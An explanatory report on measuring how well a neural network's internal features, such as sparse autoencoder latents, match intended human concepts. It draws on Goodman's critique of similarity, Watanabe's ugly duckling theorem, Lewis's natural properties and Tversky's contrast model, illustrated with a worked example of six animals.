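# Measuring the Similarity Between Learned Representations and Intended Concepts

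## What is being compared: internal features and human concepts

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. In much of this work, a researcher finds a pattern inside a network, names it after a human concept such as "dog" or "French text", and then has to judge how well the pattern matches that concept. Some measures score a single pattern against labelled examples. Others compare how a whole layer arranges a set of items with how people arrange them, or track how the output changes when researchers alter the pattern. An old philosophical objection applies to all these measures. Any two things are alike in some respect, so a similarity score depends on which respects someone chose to count.

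The comparison is needed because nobody writes the patterns by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

### Activations, directions and features

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors.

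When the trained network receives an input, each neuron in a layer produces one number, and the list of these numbers is the layer's activation. A layer of 512 neurons has an activation of 512 numbers. A language model computes a new list for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its text. The layer's representation of a hundred pictures is a matrix with one picture's activation in each row.

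An activation is also a point in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. A direction is a line through that space, and a single number gives how far an activation lies along it. For example, in a layer of two neurons with the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is a special case, with a direction such as (1, 0), where the result is just that neuron's entry in the activation.

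Researchers care about directions because properties of the input often seem to lie along them. In a well-known result on word vectors, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender had a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds a mechanical reason. A neuron computes a weighted sum, so it needs only a single step to detect a property that lies along a direction. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation and list cases where a property has a more complicated shape in activation space.

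In this report, a feature is a property of inputs that a model tracks internally, such as being written in French. The field uses the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers apply it to neurons, directions and parts of circuits. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes refers to the internal component and sometimes to the property of the input.

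Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for internal structures that correspond to a concept people can interpret. Every feature then matches some human concept by definition, which assumes part of what the measures are supposed to test. Elhage and colleagues resist defining features by human concepts, observing that a network that predicts protein shapes might track a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. The wider definition is better here because a model can track a property even if nobody has a word for it.

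### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Some neurons roughly stand for one feature, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated ones. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in a vision network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that no subtle common property explained this, because images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

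The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A layer of d neurons has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. If features use these nearly perpendicular directions, each neuron takes part in many features.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give a small example with three colours and two neurons. They assign red to (1, 0), green to (−1/2, √3/2) and blue to (−1/2, −√3/2), which are evenly spaced around a circle. The first neuron changes with all three colours, so it can't be named after just one. Different mixtures can also land on the same point. A dark red made of one third red alone lands on (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue.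 If at most two of the three colours are ever present together, each point has only one reading, but the scheme can no longer represent salmon.

So superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them.

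Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours a neuron that fires on two features.

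### What a sparse autoencoder does

If the useful units are directions rather than neurons, someone has to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length one, each f(x) is a non-negative number giving the strength of that direction in x, and b is a constant offset. Each entry in the list is called a latent. Whereas an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer, a sparse autoencoder has a middle layer wider than the input but is constrained to use only a small part of it at a time. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. Every active latent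 adds to the penalty, so most strengths end up at exactly zero. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a list of 4,096 latents.

Nothing in this training refers to human concepts. The autoencoder returns numbered directions, which are named later, usually by a language model that reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a short description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) grants that latents are easier to interpret than neurons but notes that they are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity. Naming a latent is therefore a guess that its direction represents a certain feature and that the feature matches a certain concept.

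### Making the human concept measurable

An intended concept is the human concept that a feature is supposed to match. Before researchers can compare it with a list of numbers, they have to turn it into data, using labels, judgements of similarity, or a definition or causal role.

Labels are the most common way to specify a human concept. Someone marks the inputs to which the concept applies, which records the part of its extension (the set of things it applies to) that falls within the sample. That part may not be enough to distinguish the concept from another one. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that may learn to separate huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If every wolf in the sample stands on snow and no husky does, then WOLF and SNOW have the same labels, and checking against them cannot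 tell the two concepts apart. Yes-or-no labels also treat every member alike, so a robin and a penguin count as birds to the same degree.

Similarity judgements don't require category names, because participants only rate how alike the two items in each pair are. Multidimensional scaling then places the items in a space of few dimensions so that more similar items lie closer together. This captures differences of degree that labels leave out. However, a map that places the robin near the eagle does not show where the category of birds ends. The ratings also don't record people's reasons, so someone comparing a robin with a bat may think of flight or of ancestry, and the number won't show which. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) review these methods in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* and add that comparing similarities leaves open whether two systems capture the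 same information about the world.

Unlike a sample, a definition can cover cases that nobody has labelled. If a bird is defined as a vertebrate with feathers, we can use that definition to classify a newly discovered species. But the definition depends on other concepts, as Freiesleben notes, so somebody must also make FEATHERS measurable. Many everyday concepts have no agreed definition.

A causal role defines a concept by what it does. In Freiesleben's example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve sums it could solve before. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) similarly treats concepts as variables in a causal model. One of its variables carries the information about whether two faces show the same expression, and the network needs the correct value there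 to reach the correct answer. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to a criterion of this kind because tying what a system represents to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general. For example, a part might play the role of BIRD perfectly in a quiz about garden birds but fail on penguins.

### Six animals and one feature

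The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A model has processed descriptions of six animals: robin, eagle, penguin, bat, whale and trout. The intended concept is BIRD. A researcher has found a feature F inside the model and wants to call it "bird".

| Animal | BIRD applies | F is active |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | yes | yes |
| Eagle | yes | yes |
| Penguin | yes | no |
| Bat | no | yes |
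| Whale | no | no |
| Trout | no | no |

F and BIRD agree on four of the six animals. F is inactive on the penguin and active on the bat, so it seems to respond to whether an animal flies, though six animals are limited evidence.

The table shows only whether the feature is active on the right inputs. Labels are enough to check this, and the check concerns only F.

Whether the model arranges the animals as people do depends on the whole activation, not on a single direction in it. The layer may well contain other directions, such as ones for feathers or for living in water. Together, the directions could place the penguin close to the robin and the bat far from both, as a person might, even though F on its own sorts the animals by flight. A model might also have a perfect bird feature but arrange the animals in a way that no person would recognise.

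It also matters whether the model uses the feature as the concept requires. People who learn that an animal is a bird conclude that it has feathers and hatched from an egg. If F played the same role in the model as BIRD does in people, switching it off for the eagle should disrupt the model's answers about feathers. A feature could be active on exactly the right animals and still fail this test, because later parts of the model might not use it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an internal state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still play no part in behaviour.

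### Where a mismatch does damage

Suppose an engineer believes F means "bird" and builds a monitor that raises a flag whenever F is strong. The monitor would miss penguins and wrongly flag bats. An explanation based on F would be wrong for the same animals. If a reader were told that the model gave its answer about a bat because it recognised a bird, they would look for a factual error about bats, when the model had only detected that the animal flies.

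A plausible description is weak evidence that a latent matches the concept described. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined published latents for Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. One latent described as "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When this latent was suppressed and the model was given a sentence about a funeral, it avoided "coffin" and wrote words like "casket" instead, so the latent's effect on the output depended on spelling rather than meaning. Another latent, described as representing exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was active on a photographer's exposure settings. A different coffee latent matched its concept much better. It was active on German and Japanese passages as well as English ones, though not on "ristretto" or "crema". These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common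 the bad cases are.

Such errors carry over into anything built on the latents. *GateWatch* (2026), which builds monitors from logical rules over latents, acknowledges that a latent may miss relevant cases or activate on irrelevant ones, causing the monitor to err even when its rule is correct.

An ordinary test can easily miss the problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tried ten latents as monitors, each meant to indicate that the model would predict a particular name as the indirect object of a sentence, the person to whom something is given. It tested each latent on 50 prompts where the name was the indirect object and 200 where the name did not occur. All ten separated the two groups perfectly, but a latent that detected the name in any role could have done the same, because no prompt contained the name in another role. A test of F on the robin, the eagle, the whale and the trout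 would have the same flaw and would not reveal any problem with the label "bird".

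## Why counting shared properties cannot measure similarity

Counting shared properties cannot measure how similar two things are unless someone first decides which properties to include, because otherwise the count is the same for every pair. A robin seems to share much more with an eagle than with a whale if we count properties such as flying, having feathers and hatching from eggs. Since the result depends on which properties we choose, counting is not a neutral way to compare things, including a model's features with human concepts.

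### Goodman's argument

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that counting shared properties cannot measure similarity. He began with the fact that any two things have at least one property in common. A robin and a teapot, for example, are both something other than a trout. If one shared property were enough to make things similar, everything would be similar to everything else. Requiring similar things to share all their properties would make nothing similar to anything else, because no two things have all their properties in common.

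Goodman argued that counting shared properties cannot show that one pair of things is more alike than another, because every pair shares exactly the same number. He imagined a universe containing only three things and treated a property as a class of things. Any two of the three are both members of exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three, so each pair shares two properties. In a universe of n things, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

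### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, proved a general version and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling. If all properties count, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Given n objects, if every subset of them counts as a property, any two of the objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

The proof only requires counting. Each of the n objects is either in a given set or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. For any two different objects a and b, the sets that contain both can differ only in which of the other n − 2 objects they contain, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² of them. This number is the same for every pair because it doesn't depend on what a and b are. By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² sets contain a but not b, 2ⁿ⁻² contain b but not a, and 2ⁿ⁻² contain neither.

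With the six animals there are 2⁶ = 64 sets, including the empty set and the set of all six. To count the sets containing both the robin and the eagle, we decide freely about the penguin, bat, whale and trout, which gives 2⁴ = 16. To count those containing both the robin and the trout, we decide about the eagle, penguin, bat and whale, and get 16 again. Each pair also has 16 sets that contain neither animal. So any two animals agree on 32 of the 64 properties and disagree on the other 32. (Goodman left out the empty set, which makes the total 63 but doesn't affect the number that a pair shares.)

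We can also see this result geometrically by treating each animal as a point with 64 coordinates, one for each set. A coordinate is 1 if the animal belongs to that set and 0 if it doesn't. Any two animals differ in 32 coordinates, so all six points are equally far apart, and the robin is no closer to the eagle than to the trout.

The 64 sets include the extension of BIRD (robin, eagle, penguin), the set of animals on which feature F is active (robin, eagle, bat), and miscellaneous sets such as (robin, whale, trout). We can rank pairs of animals by similarity once we drop most of these sets. Suppose we keep only the properties of having feathers, flying, suckling young and living in water. The robin and the eagle agree on all four, while the robin and the trout agree only on suckling, because neither does it.

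A different list of properties can give a different ranking. If the properties are having an R and having an O in the animal's English name, the robin matches the trout on both and the eagle on neither. Spelling is a poor way to classify animals, but a language model's representations can depend on it, as the coffee latent that was also active on "coffin" did.

### Why a sensible starting list is not enough

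Starting with a few sensible features instead of arbitrary sets does not avoid the problem if logical combinations of those features count too. Watanabe's own theorem concerns predicates, which are expressions such as "flies" that are true or false of a thing. Joining predicates with "and", "or" and "not" gives further predicates. According to 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, k yes-or-no features give 2ᵏ possible descriptions of an object and 2 to the power 2ᵏ distinct logical combinations.

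Take just "flies" and "has feathers". There are four possible descriptions. The robin has both features, the penguin only feathers, the bat only flight and the trout neither. There are 16 logically distinct combinations, and any two of these four animals share exactly four of them. The robin and the penguin started with one feature in common and the robin and the trout with none, but both pairs end up level:

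| True of both robin and penguin | True of both robin and trout |
|---|---|
| Has feathers | Flies if and only if it has feathers |
| Has feathers or flies | Flies or has no feathers |
| Has feathers or doesn't fly | Has feathers or doesn't fly |
| Flies or doesn't fly | Flies or doesn't fly |

Logic alone gives no reason to treat "has feathers" as a real property and "flies if and only if it has feathers" as an artificial one. Call the second property G. It is true of the robin and the trout and false of the penguin and the bat. Someone who started with "flies" and G could define "has feathers" as "flies if and only if G", and would regard "has feathers" as the artificial property.

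Both starting lists carry the same information about each animal, but they rank the penguin and the trout in opposite orders of similarity to the robin. With "flies" and "has feathers", the robin matches the penguin on one property and the trout on none. With "flies" and G, it matches the trout on one property and the penguin on none.

### What the theorem assumes

Nobody believes that all pairs of things are equally similar. The mathematics is sound, so something must be wrong with the assumptions that connect it to similarity. There are three of them:

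- Properties are sets of objects.
- Every set counts as a property.
- Similarity depends only on how many properties two things share, with every property counting equally.

### Are properties just sets?

Philosophers call properties intensional if they can differ even when they have the same extension, meaning that they apply to exactly the same things. Among the six animals, having feathers, having a beak and laying hard-shelled eggs each apply only to the robin, the eagle and the penguin. If these three properties are counted separately instead of as one, the robin and the penguin share two more properties, which may break the tie.

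Goodman dismissed this suggestion because nobody can reliably tell intensional properties apart, let alone count them, but having feathers and having a beak are plainly different properties. David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) gives a better answer by treating a property as a set of possible as well as actual things. An animal with a beak and no feathers is possible, so the two properties are different sets. But if every set of possible things counts as a property, the theorem applies to this larger collection, and any two things again share the same number of properties.

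Some properties, such as having three sides and having three angles, apply to the same things in every possible case. Ben Blumson (2022) argues in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that we shouldn't count such properties separately when measuring resemblance, because that would count one similarity twice.

The tie among the six animals broke in favor of the robin and the penguin because someone listed three properties for the set of birds and perhaps none for the set of robin, whale and trout. Listing a set three times has the same effect as giving it three times the weight. Using intensional properties therefore changes the result only by weighting the sets, and it doesn't explain where the weights should come from.

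### Does every set count?

The assumption that every set counts as a property is more natural to reject. In his essay *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) considered defining similarity by shared properties and objected that this only moves the difficulty to deciding what counts as a property. Any two things are both members of countless sets, but few of those sets are kinds in the ordinary sense, such as birds or green things.

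Lewis calls the full range of properties abundant because it includes one for every set, however miscellaneous. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties, whether they are perfect duplicates or utterly different. To address this, he proposed that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property genuinely resemble each other, and natural properties are also the ones that matter to what things can cause. He drew on David Armstrong's theory, which excludes properties such as being golden, wooden or owned by Fred. For Lewis, the difference between natural and unnatural properties is objective and comes in degrees. Being metallic, for example, can be fairly natural without being perfectly natural.

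On this view, the robin and the eagle are more alike than the robin and the trout because they share more natural properties, regardless of anyone's interests. That would answer Goodman if we could tell which properties are natural.

Lewis's clearest examples of natural properties come from physics, such as mass and charge, but these don't make a robin resemble an eagle. For everyday properties, he suggested looking at definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that, on this idea, one property is more natural than another if it has a simpler definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. The entry leaves open whether this works. It isn't a usable procedure, since nobody has written a definition of BIRD in terms of mass and charge and compared its length with that of a rival's definition.

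Other philosophers have tried to use general rules to limit which properties count. Blumson shows that under several such rules, every two things still share the same number of properties. Excluding properties that nothing has doesn't change the count, because two things can't share such a property. If only the most specific descriptions count, each thing fits exactly one, so any two things with different descriptions score zero.

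Armstrong's rules are in between. They allow "and" properties, provided that something has both parts, but not "or" properties. Following an argument by John Bacon, Blumson shows that these rules fail too. Suppose having feathers and flying are both properties. The robin has both, so "has feathers and flies" is also a property. But "has feathers" is logically equivalent to "has feathers, or has feathers and flies". If equivalent predicates stand for the same property, having feathers is an "or" property, which the rules forbid unless its two parts are the same property. So "has feathers" and "has feathers and flies" must stand for the same property. The same argument applies to "flies", so all three stand for one property. Each thing therefore has at most one property, and again any two different things share none.

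Blumson doesn't claim to rule out every theory of this kind. A plain list of properties can break the tie, as the list of feathers, flight, milk and water did. The failed rules were meant to produce such a list from logical form alone, but logical form doesn't distinguish feathers from G.

### Is infinity to blame?

Many versions of the argument emphasize that things have infinitely many properties. Goodman notes that in an infinite universe, every pair of things shares infinitely many properties. Infinite totals often behave strangely, so the whole problem might seem to be a puzzle about infinity.

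The infinite case needs extra assumptions. One is that any collection of predicates, however large, can be joined by "or" into a single predicate. This is doubtful if predicates must be finitely long, though a short predicate can sometimes replace an infinite list. As Blumson points out, "is an odd number of years old" covers "is one year old", "is three years old" and so on.

But rejecting these assumptions wouldn't remove the tie, because it already appears with six animals and the 64 sets they form. Any two of the animals share 16 of the 48 properties that at least one of them has, so if we measure similarity as this proportion, every pair scores one third. With infinitely many properties, the proportion would also be undefined.

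### Weighting the properties

The remaining assumption is that all properties count equally. Blumson keeps the abundant properties but gives them different weights, so that similarity depends on the total weight of the properties two things share and the total weight of those they don't. This is at least as flexible as a restricted list, because a list amounts to giving every property a weight of one or zero.

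For example, suppose having feathers has weight 3, flying has weight 1 and nothing else counts. The robin has both properties, for a total weight of 4. It shares feathers with the penguin, so their similarity is 3/4. It shares flight with the bat, so their similarity is 1/4. These weights favour the grouping that BIRD makes. If we swap them, the robin is closer to the bat than to the penguin, which favours the grouping that feature F makes.

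Blumson also asks how the weight of a compound property should relate to the weights of its parts, which the two-property example leaves out. He defines the peculiarity p of a property as one minus its weight, on a scale from 0 to 1. A property that everything has gets the maximum peculiarity and so no weight. For two properties A and B that nothing can have together, the rule is:

p(A or B) ≥ p(A) + p(B)

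It follows that adding an alternative never makes a property weigh more. "Has feathers or flies" divides into "has feathers" and "flies without feathers", which exclude each other, so its peculiarity is at least that of "has feathers". For similar reasons, adding a condition never makes a property weigh less. This fits the intuition that two red squares have more in common than two things that are each red or square.

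The rule uses "at least" rather than "equals" because joining two properties with "or" can produce a less natural one. Suppose being red and being green are both perfectly natural, with a peculiarity of zero. With an equals sign, "red or green" would also have zero peculiarity, although the things it covers are more varied than the red things alone or the green things alone.

Blumson admits that infinity still causes a problem here. A two-kilogram object is more similar in mass to a three-kilogram object than to a ten-kilogram one, so some property that only the lighter two share must have positive weight. Suppose that property is having a mass between one and four kilograms. Infinitely many narrower properties, such as having a mass between one and 3.5 kilograms, imply this one and must have at least as much weight. The lighter two share all of those whose range starts at one kilogram and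 ends above three, so their total shared weight is infinite and the proportion is undefined.

Even in finite cases, these rules leave the weights largely undetermined. If a permitted weighting puts the robin closer to the penguin than to the bat, swapping "flies" and "has feathers" wherever they occur produces a weighting that puts the robin closer to the bat than to the penguin. This new weighting is also permitted, because the rules depend only on logical relations, and the swap preserves those.

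We therefore need something other than logic to choose between the two. Lewis would appeal to objective naturalness, and Goodman to importance, which he thought depends on context and interests. Blumson's proposal is compatible with either view.

The theorem thus establishes that any ranking of pairs by similarity requires selecting or weighting properties first. It does not establish that all selections are equally good. That conclusion would also require the strong claim that only logic could give a reason for preferring one selection to another, which the theorem does not support. A biologist who gives feathers more weight than the letter R isn't making a logical mistake and may have excellent reasons. For a neural network, one place to look for such reasons is prediction.

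### Grue, and how a learner generalises

Goodman had already raised a similar problem about prediction, using an invented colour word, "grue". *Counterfactuals and Grue* gives his original definition, under which a thing is grue if it is green and observed before a time t, or blue and not observed before t. Let t be midnight tonight. Every emerald observed so far is green, so every one is also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis implies that an emerald first observed tomorrow will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

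The objection that the definition of "grue" includes a date, while that of "green" doesn't, depends on which words we start with. We can define "bleen" as blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would then need a date to define "green", as grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t.

This is the same move as with feathers and G. For anything that is either green or blue, being grue amounts to being green if and only if somebody has observed it before t. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as two examples of one kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

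Grue therefore undermines the idea that we predict by assuming the future will be like the past. Goodman held that the future will always be like the past in some way. A prediction has to specify which way. If several measurements lie on a straight line, the next one could be like them by continuing the line. But any other value would also be like them in lying on a shared curve, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier points.

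Quine argued that we expect the next emerald to be green because two green things seem more similar to us than two things that are merely grue, one of which might be green and the other blue. Goodman called predicates that support good predictions projectible. Quine proposed that projectible predicates are those true of all and only the things of a kind, where the members of a kind belong together by our standard of similarity.

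Such a standard must exist before learning starts. In Quine's example, an animal gets a reward for responding to a red circle. It will then respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, because the ellipse is more like the circle. If the animal had no prior sense of which qualities are closer to each other, every new stimulus would be equally similar to the old one, and it could never form a habit. Quine thought that natural selection had shaped this innate sense of similarity and that science later refined it.

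Suppose a learner without one has to work out which of the 64 sets of the six animals a new word stands for, and at first considers all of them equally likely. A teacher applies the word to the robin and the eagle. Sixteen sets contain both. Eight of these contain the penguin and eight don't, so the learner gives even odds that the word applies to the penguin. The same goes for the trout. If the teacher adds that the word doesn't apply to the whale, eight sets remain. Four of them contain the penguin and four contain the trout, so the odds are still even. However many animals the teacher labels, the odds for each of the others stay even.

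A learner that favours some sets over others can do better, but what it learns depends on which sets it favours. Suppose the teacher applies the word to the robin and the eagle but not to the whale or the trout. Four sets fit these labels: the robin and the eagle alone, those two with the penguin, those two with the bat, and those two with both. Two learners can fit all four labels and still disagree about the other animals, because one that gives most weight to feathers will extend the word to the penguin but not the bat, and one that gives most weight to flight will do the opposite.

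Olson draws a more radical conclusion from grue in *Similarity, Properties and Concepts*, arguing that anyone who explains similarity by shared properties has no satisfying answer to a sceptic who says that predictions using "grue" are as well supported as those using "green". Lewis can reply that being green is more natural than being grue. But the sceptic can ask why green should have a special status in nature, and repeating that green is natural doesn't answer that.

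The sceptic asks what justifies a prediction before the result is known. The result can then rule out one of the two hypotheses. If the emerald the miner digs up tomorrow is green, the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue is false, and anyone who relied on it can recognise their mistake in either vocabulary.

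## Similarity relative to respects and context

Goodman accepted that people compare things successfully every day, and thought they could because context settles which properties matter and how much. His example is a set of bags at an airport check-in desk. An onlooker may notice their shape, size, colour and make, but the pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about their destination and owner. Which two bags are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them and why.

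Similarity judgements also depend on what the person judging knows. Goodman imagines three glasses. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person who knows what the glasses contain will group the first with the third.

Goodman compared similarity to motion. "The suitcase is moving" is incomplete until we add a frame of reference, such as the ground or the aircraft cabin, and "these suitcases are similar" is incomplete until we say in what respect. However, naming the respect makes the word "similar" unnecessary, whereas naming the frame only completes the claim about motion. If two suitcases are similar in that both are red, we can just say that both are red. Gentner and Medina (1998), in *Similarity and the development of rules*, summarize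 this criticism as a dilemma in which similarity is uninformative before we specify the respects and superfluous afterwards.

The second half of the dilemma is too strong. Suitcases of 20 and 21 kilograms are similar in weight without having the same weight. Most judgements of similarity also combine several respects. One bag may match another in colour, differ slightly in size and differ a lot in weight, but we can't determine from those facts alone how similar the bags are overall. A theory of similarity still has to explain how people combine the respects.

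### Similarity as distance

The traditional theory in psychology treats things as points in a space and similarity as closeness. Any distance δ has to satisfy three axioms:

- **Minimality:** δ(a, b) ≥ δ(a, a) = 0. Everything is at distance zero from itself, and nothing is closer than that.
- **Symmetry:** δ(a, b) = δ(b, a).
- **Triangle inequality:** δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c). Going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going directly.

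In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky gave evidence against all three. Minimality implies that everything is equally similar to itself. But when people judge whether two identical stimuli are the same, they are right more often for some stimuli than for others. In some recognition experiments, people identify an object as a different object more often than as itself. These results count against minimality only if such errors measure similarity.

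The evidence against symmetry is more direct. Tversky asked 69 Israeli students which of two phrases they preferred, and 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. That preference could reflect English or Hebrew style, so he also had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with each pair's order reversed between the groups. Average ratings were higher when the question asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

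He found the same pattern in a task with no such phrases. Participants saw two letters in quick succession and said whether they were identical, knowing in advance which letter would serve as the standard. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

Tversky challenged the triangle inequality by pointing out that Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. *Networks of Emotion Concepts* reports the same pattern in ratings of emotion words. People judged "love" highly similar to both "missing" and "forgiving", but judged those two very dissimilar to each other.

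Tversky thought such cases cast doubt on the triangle inequality without refuting it, because ratings don't fix the zero point of a distance scale. For example, distances of 1, 1 and 5 violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it and stay in the same order. Adding a constant can't make asymmetric judgements symmetric, however. An ordinary distance between two activations is symmetric, so it can't reproduce a human judgement that changes with the order of the items.

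### The contrast model

Tversky proposed replacing points with sets of features. His contrast model is:

s(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A\B) − βf(B\A)

A and B are the sets of features of a and b. A∩B contains the features they share, A\B those that only a has, and B\A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are non-negative weights on the three terms, so shared features raise similarity and distinctive ones lower it.

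The asymmetry comes from α and β. When people judge how similar a is to b, Tversky suggested, they focus on a, so the features that only a has count for more than the features that only b has (α > β). To see the effect, suppose the features that North Korea and China share have a salience of 10, those of North Korea alone 2, and those of China alone 6, because the students know more about China. Let θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5. Then:

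- North Korea to China: 10 − 2 − 0.5 × 6 = 5
- China to North Korea: 10 − 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 3

If the question is how similar the two countries are to each other, neither is the focus. With α = β = 1, their similarity is 10 − 2 − 6 = 2 in either order.

In the model, one pair can also be both more similar and more different than another. Tversky asked 30 students which pair was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and 67% chose the Germanys. He asked another 30 which pair was more different, and 70% also chose the Germanys. The students knew more about the Germanys, so that pair had more shared features and more distinctive ones. People apparently give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference.

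Applying the formula requires a list of features, which Tversky got from participants in one study. Forty people listed the characteristics of 12 vehicles, such as a bus, a raft and a sled, and 48 others rated how similar the vehicles were. Predictions based on counts of shared and distinctive features had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. Weighting each feature by how many people had mentioned it raised the correlation to 0.87. This is good evidence for the model, since the features came from people who hadn't rated the pairs. It also shows that weighting features improves the predictions even when people have already narrowed the list.

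### How other items change the judgement

Feathers don't help us sort the robin, the eagle and the penguin, because all three birds have them. Once we add the trout, feathers separate the birds from the fish. Tversky argued that features become more salient when they are useful for sorting the items being compared. Adding or replacing one item can therefore change how similar two others seem.

He tested this by asking two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. The groups had the same options except for one country:

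| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky argued that the third option changed how people grouped the countries. When other students sorted each set of four into two pairs, 60% put Austria with Sweden if the set included Poland, and 96% put Austria with Hungary if it included Norway. Across 20 such sets, similarity choices shifted by an average of 9 percentage points.

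A simpler explanation is what Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, call substitution. Norway may take votes from Sweden, and Poland from Hungary, without changing how similar any country seems to Austria. If we give all of Norway's votes to Sweden and all of Poland's to Hungary, Sweden's share falls from 49% to 40%, instead of to 14%.

Evers and Lakens repeated the studies with larger samples and also asked participants to rank all the options. Substitution can take first-choice votes from Sweden, but it gives participants no reason to move Sweden below Hungary in a ranking. They found an average effect of 4.75% in the choices and no sign of an effect once they excluded substitution. The Austria result is therefore weak evidence that context changes perceived similarity, although it is a standard example.

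Another of Tversky's experiments avoids the problem because participants gave ratings, so the options didn't compete for votes. Groups of 30 to 36 people rated the similarity of pairs of neighbouring countries. Some groups saw only European pairs or only American pairs, and others saw a mixture. The average rating was higher in the mixed lists, where being European or American distinguished some pairs from others. The difference was only just statistically significant.

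### Conceptual spaces

Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, returns to treating similarity as distance, but without a single fixed space. He describes objects by quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight, brightness and pitch, and groups these dimensions into domains. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* explains that dimensions belong to the same domain if perception can't separate them, as with the pitch and volume of a sound.

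In a common version of the theory, the overall distance between x and y is a weighted sum of their distances in each domain:

d(x, y) = w₁d₁(x, y) + w₂d₂(x, y) + …

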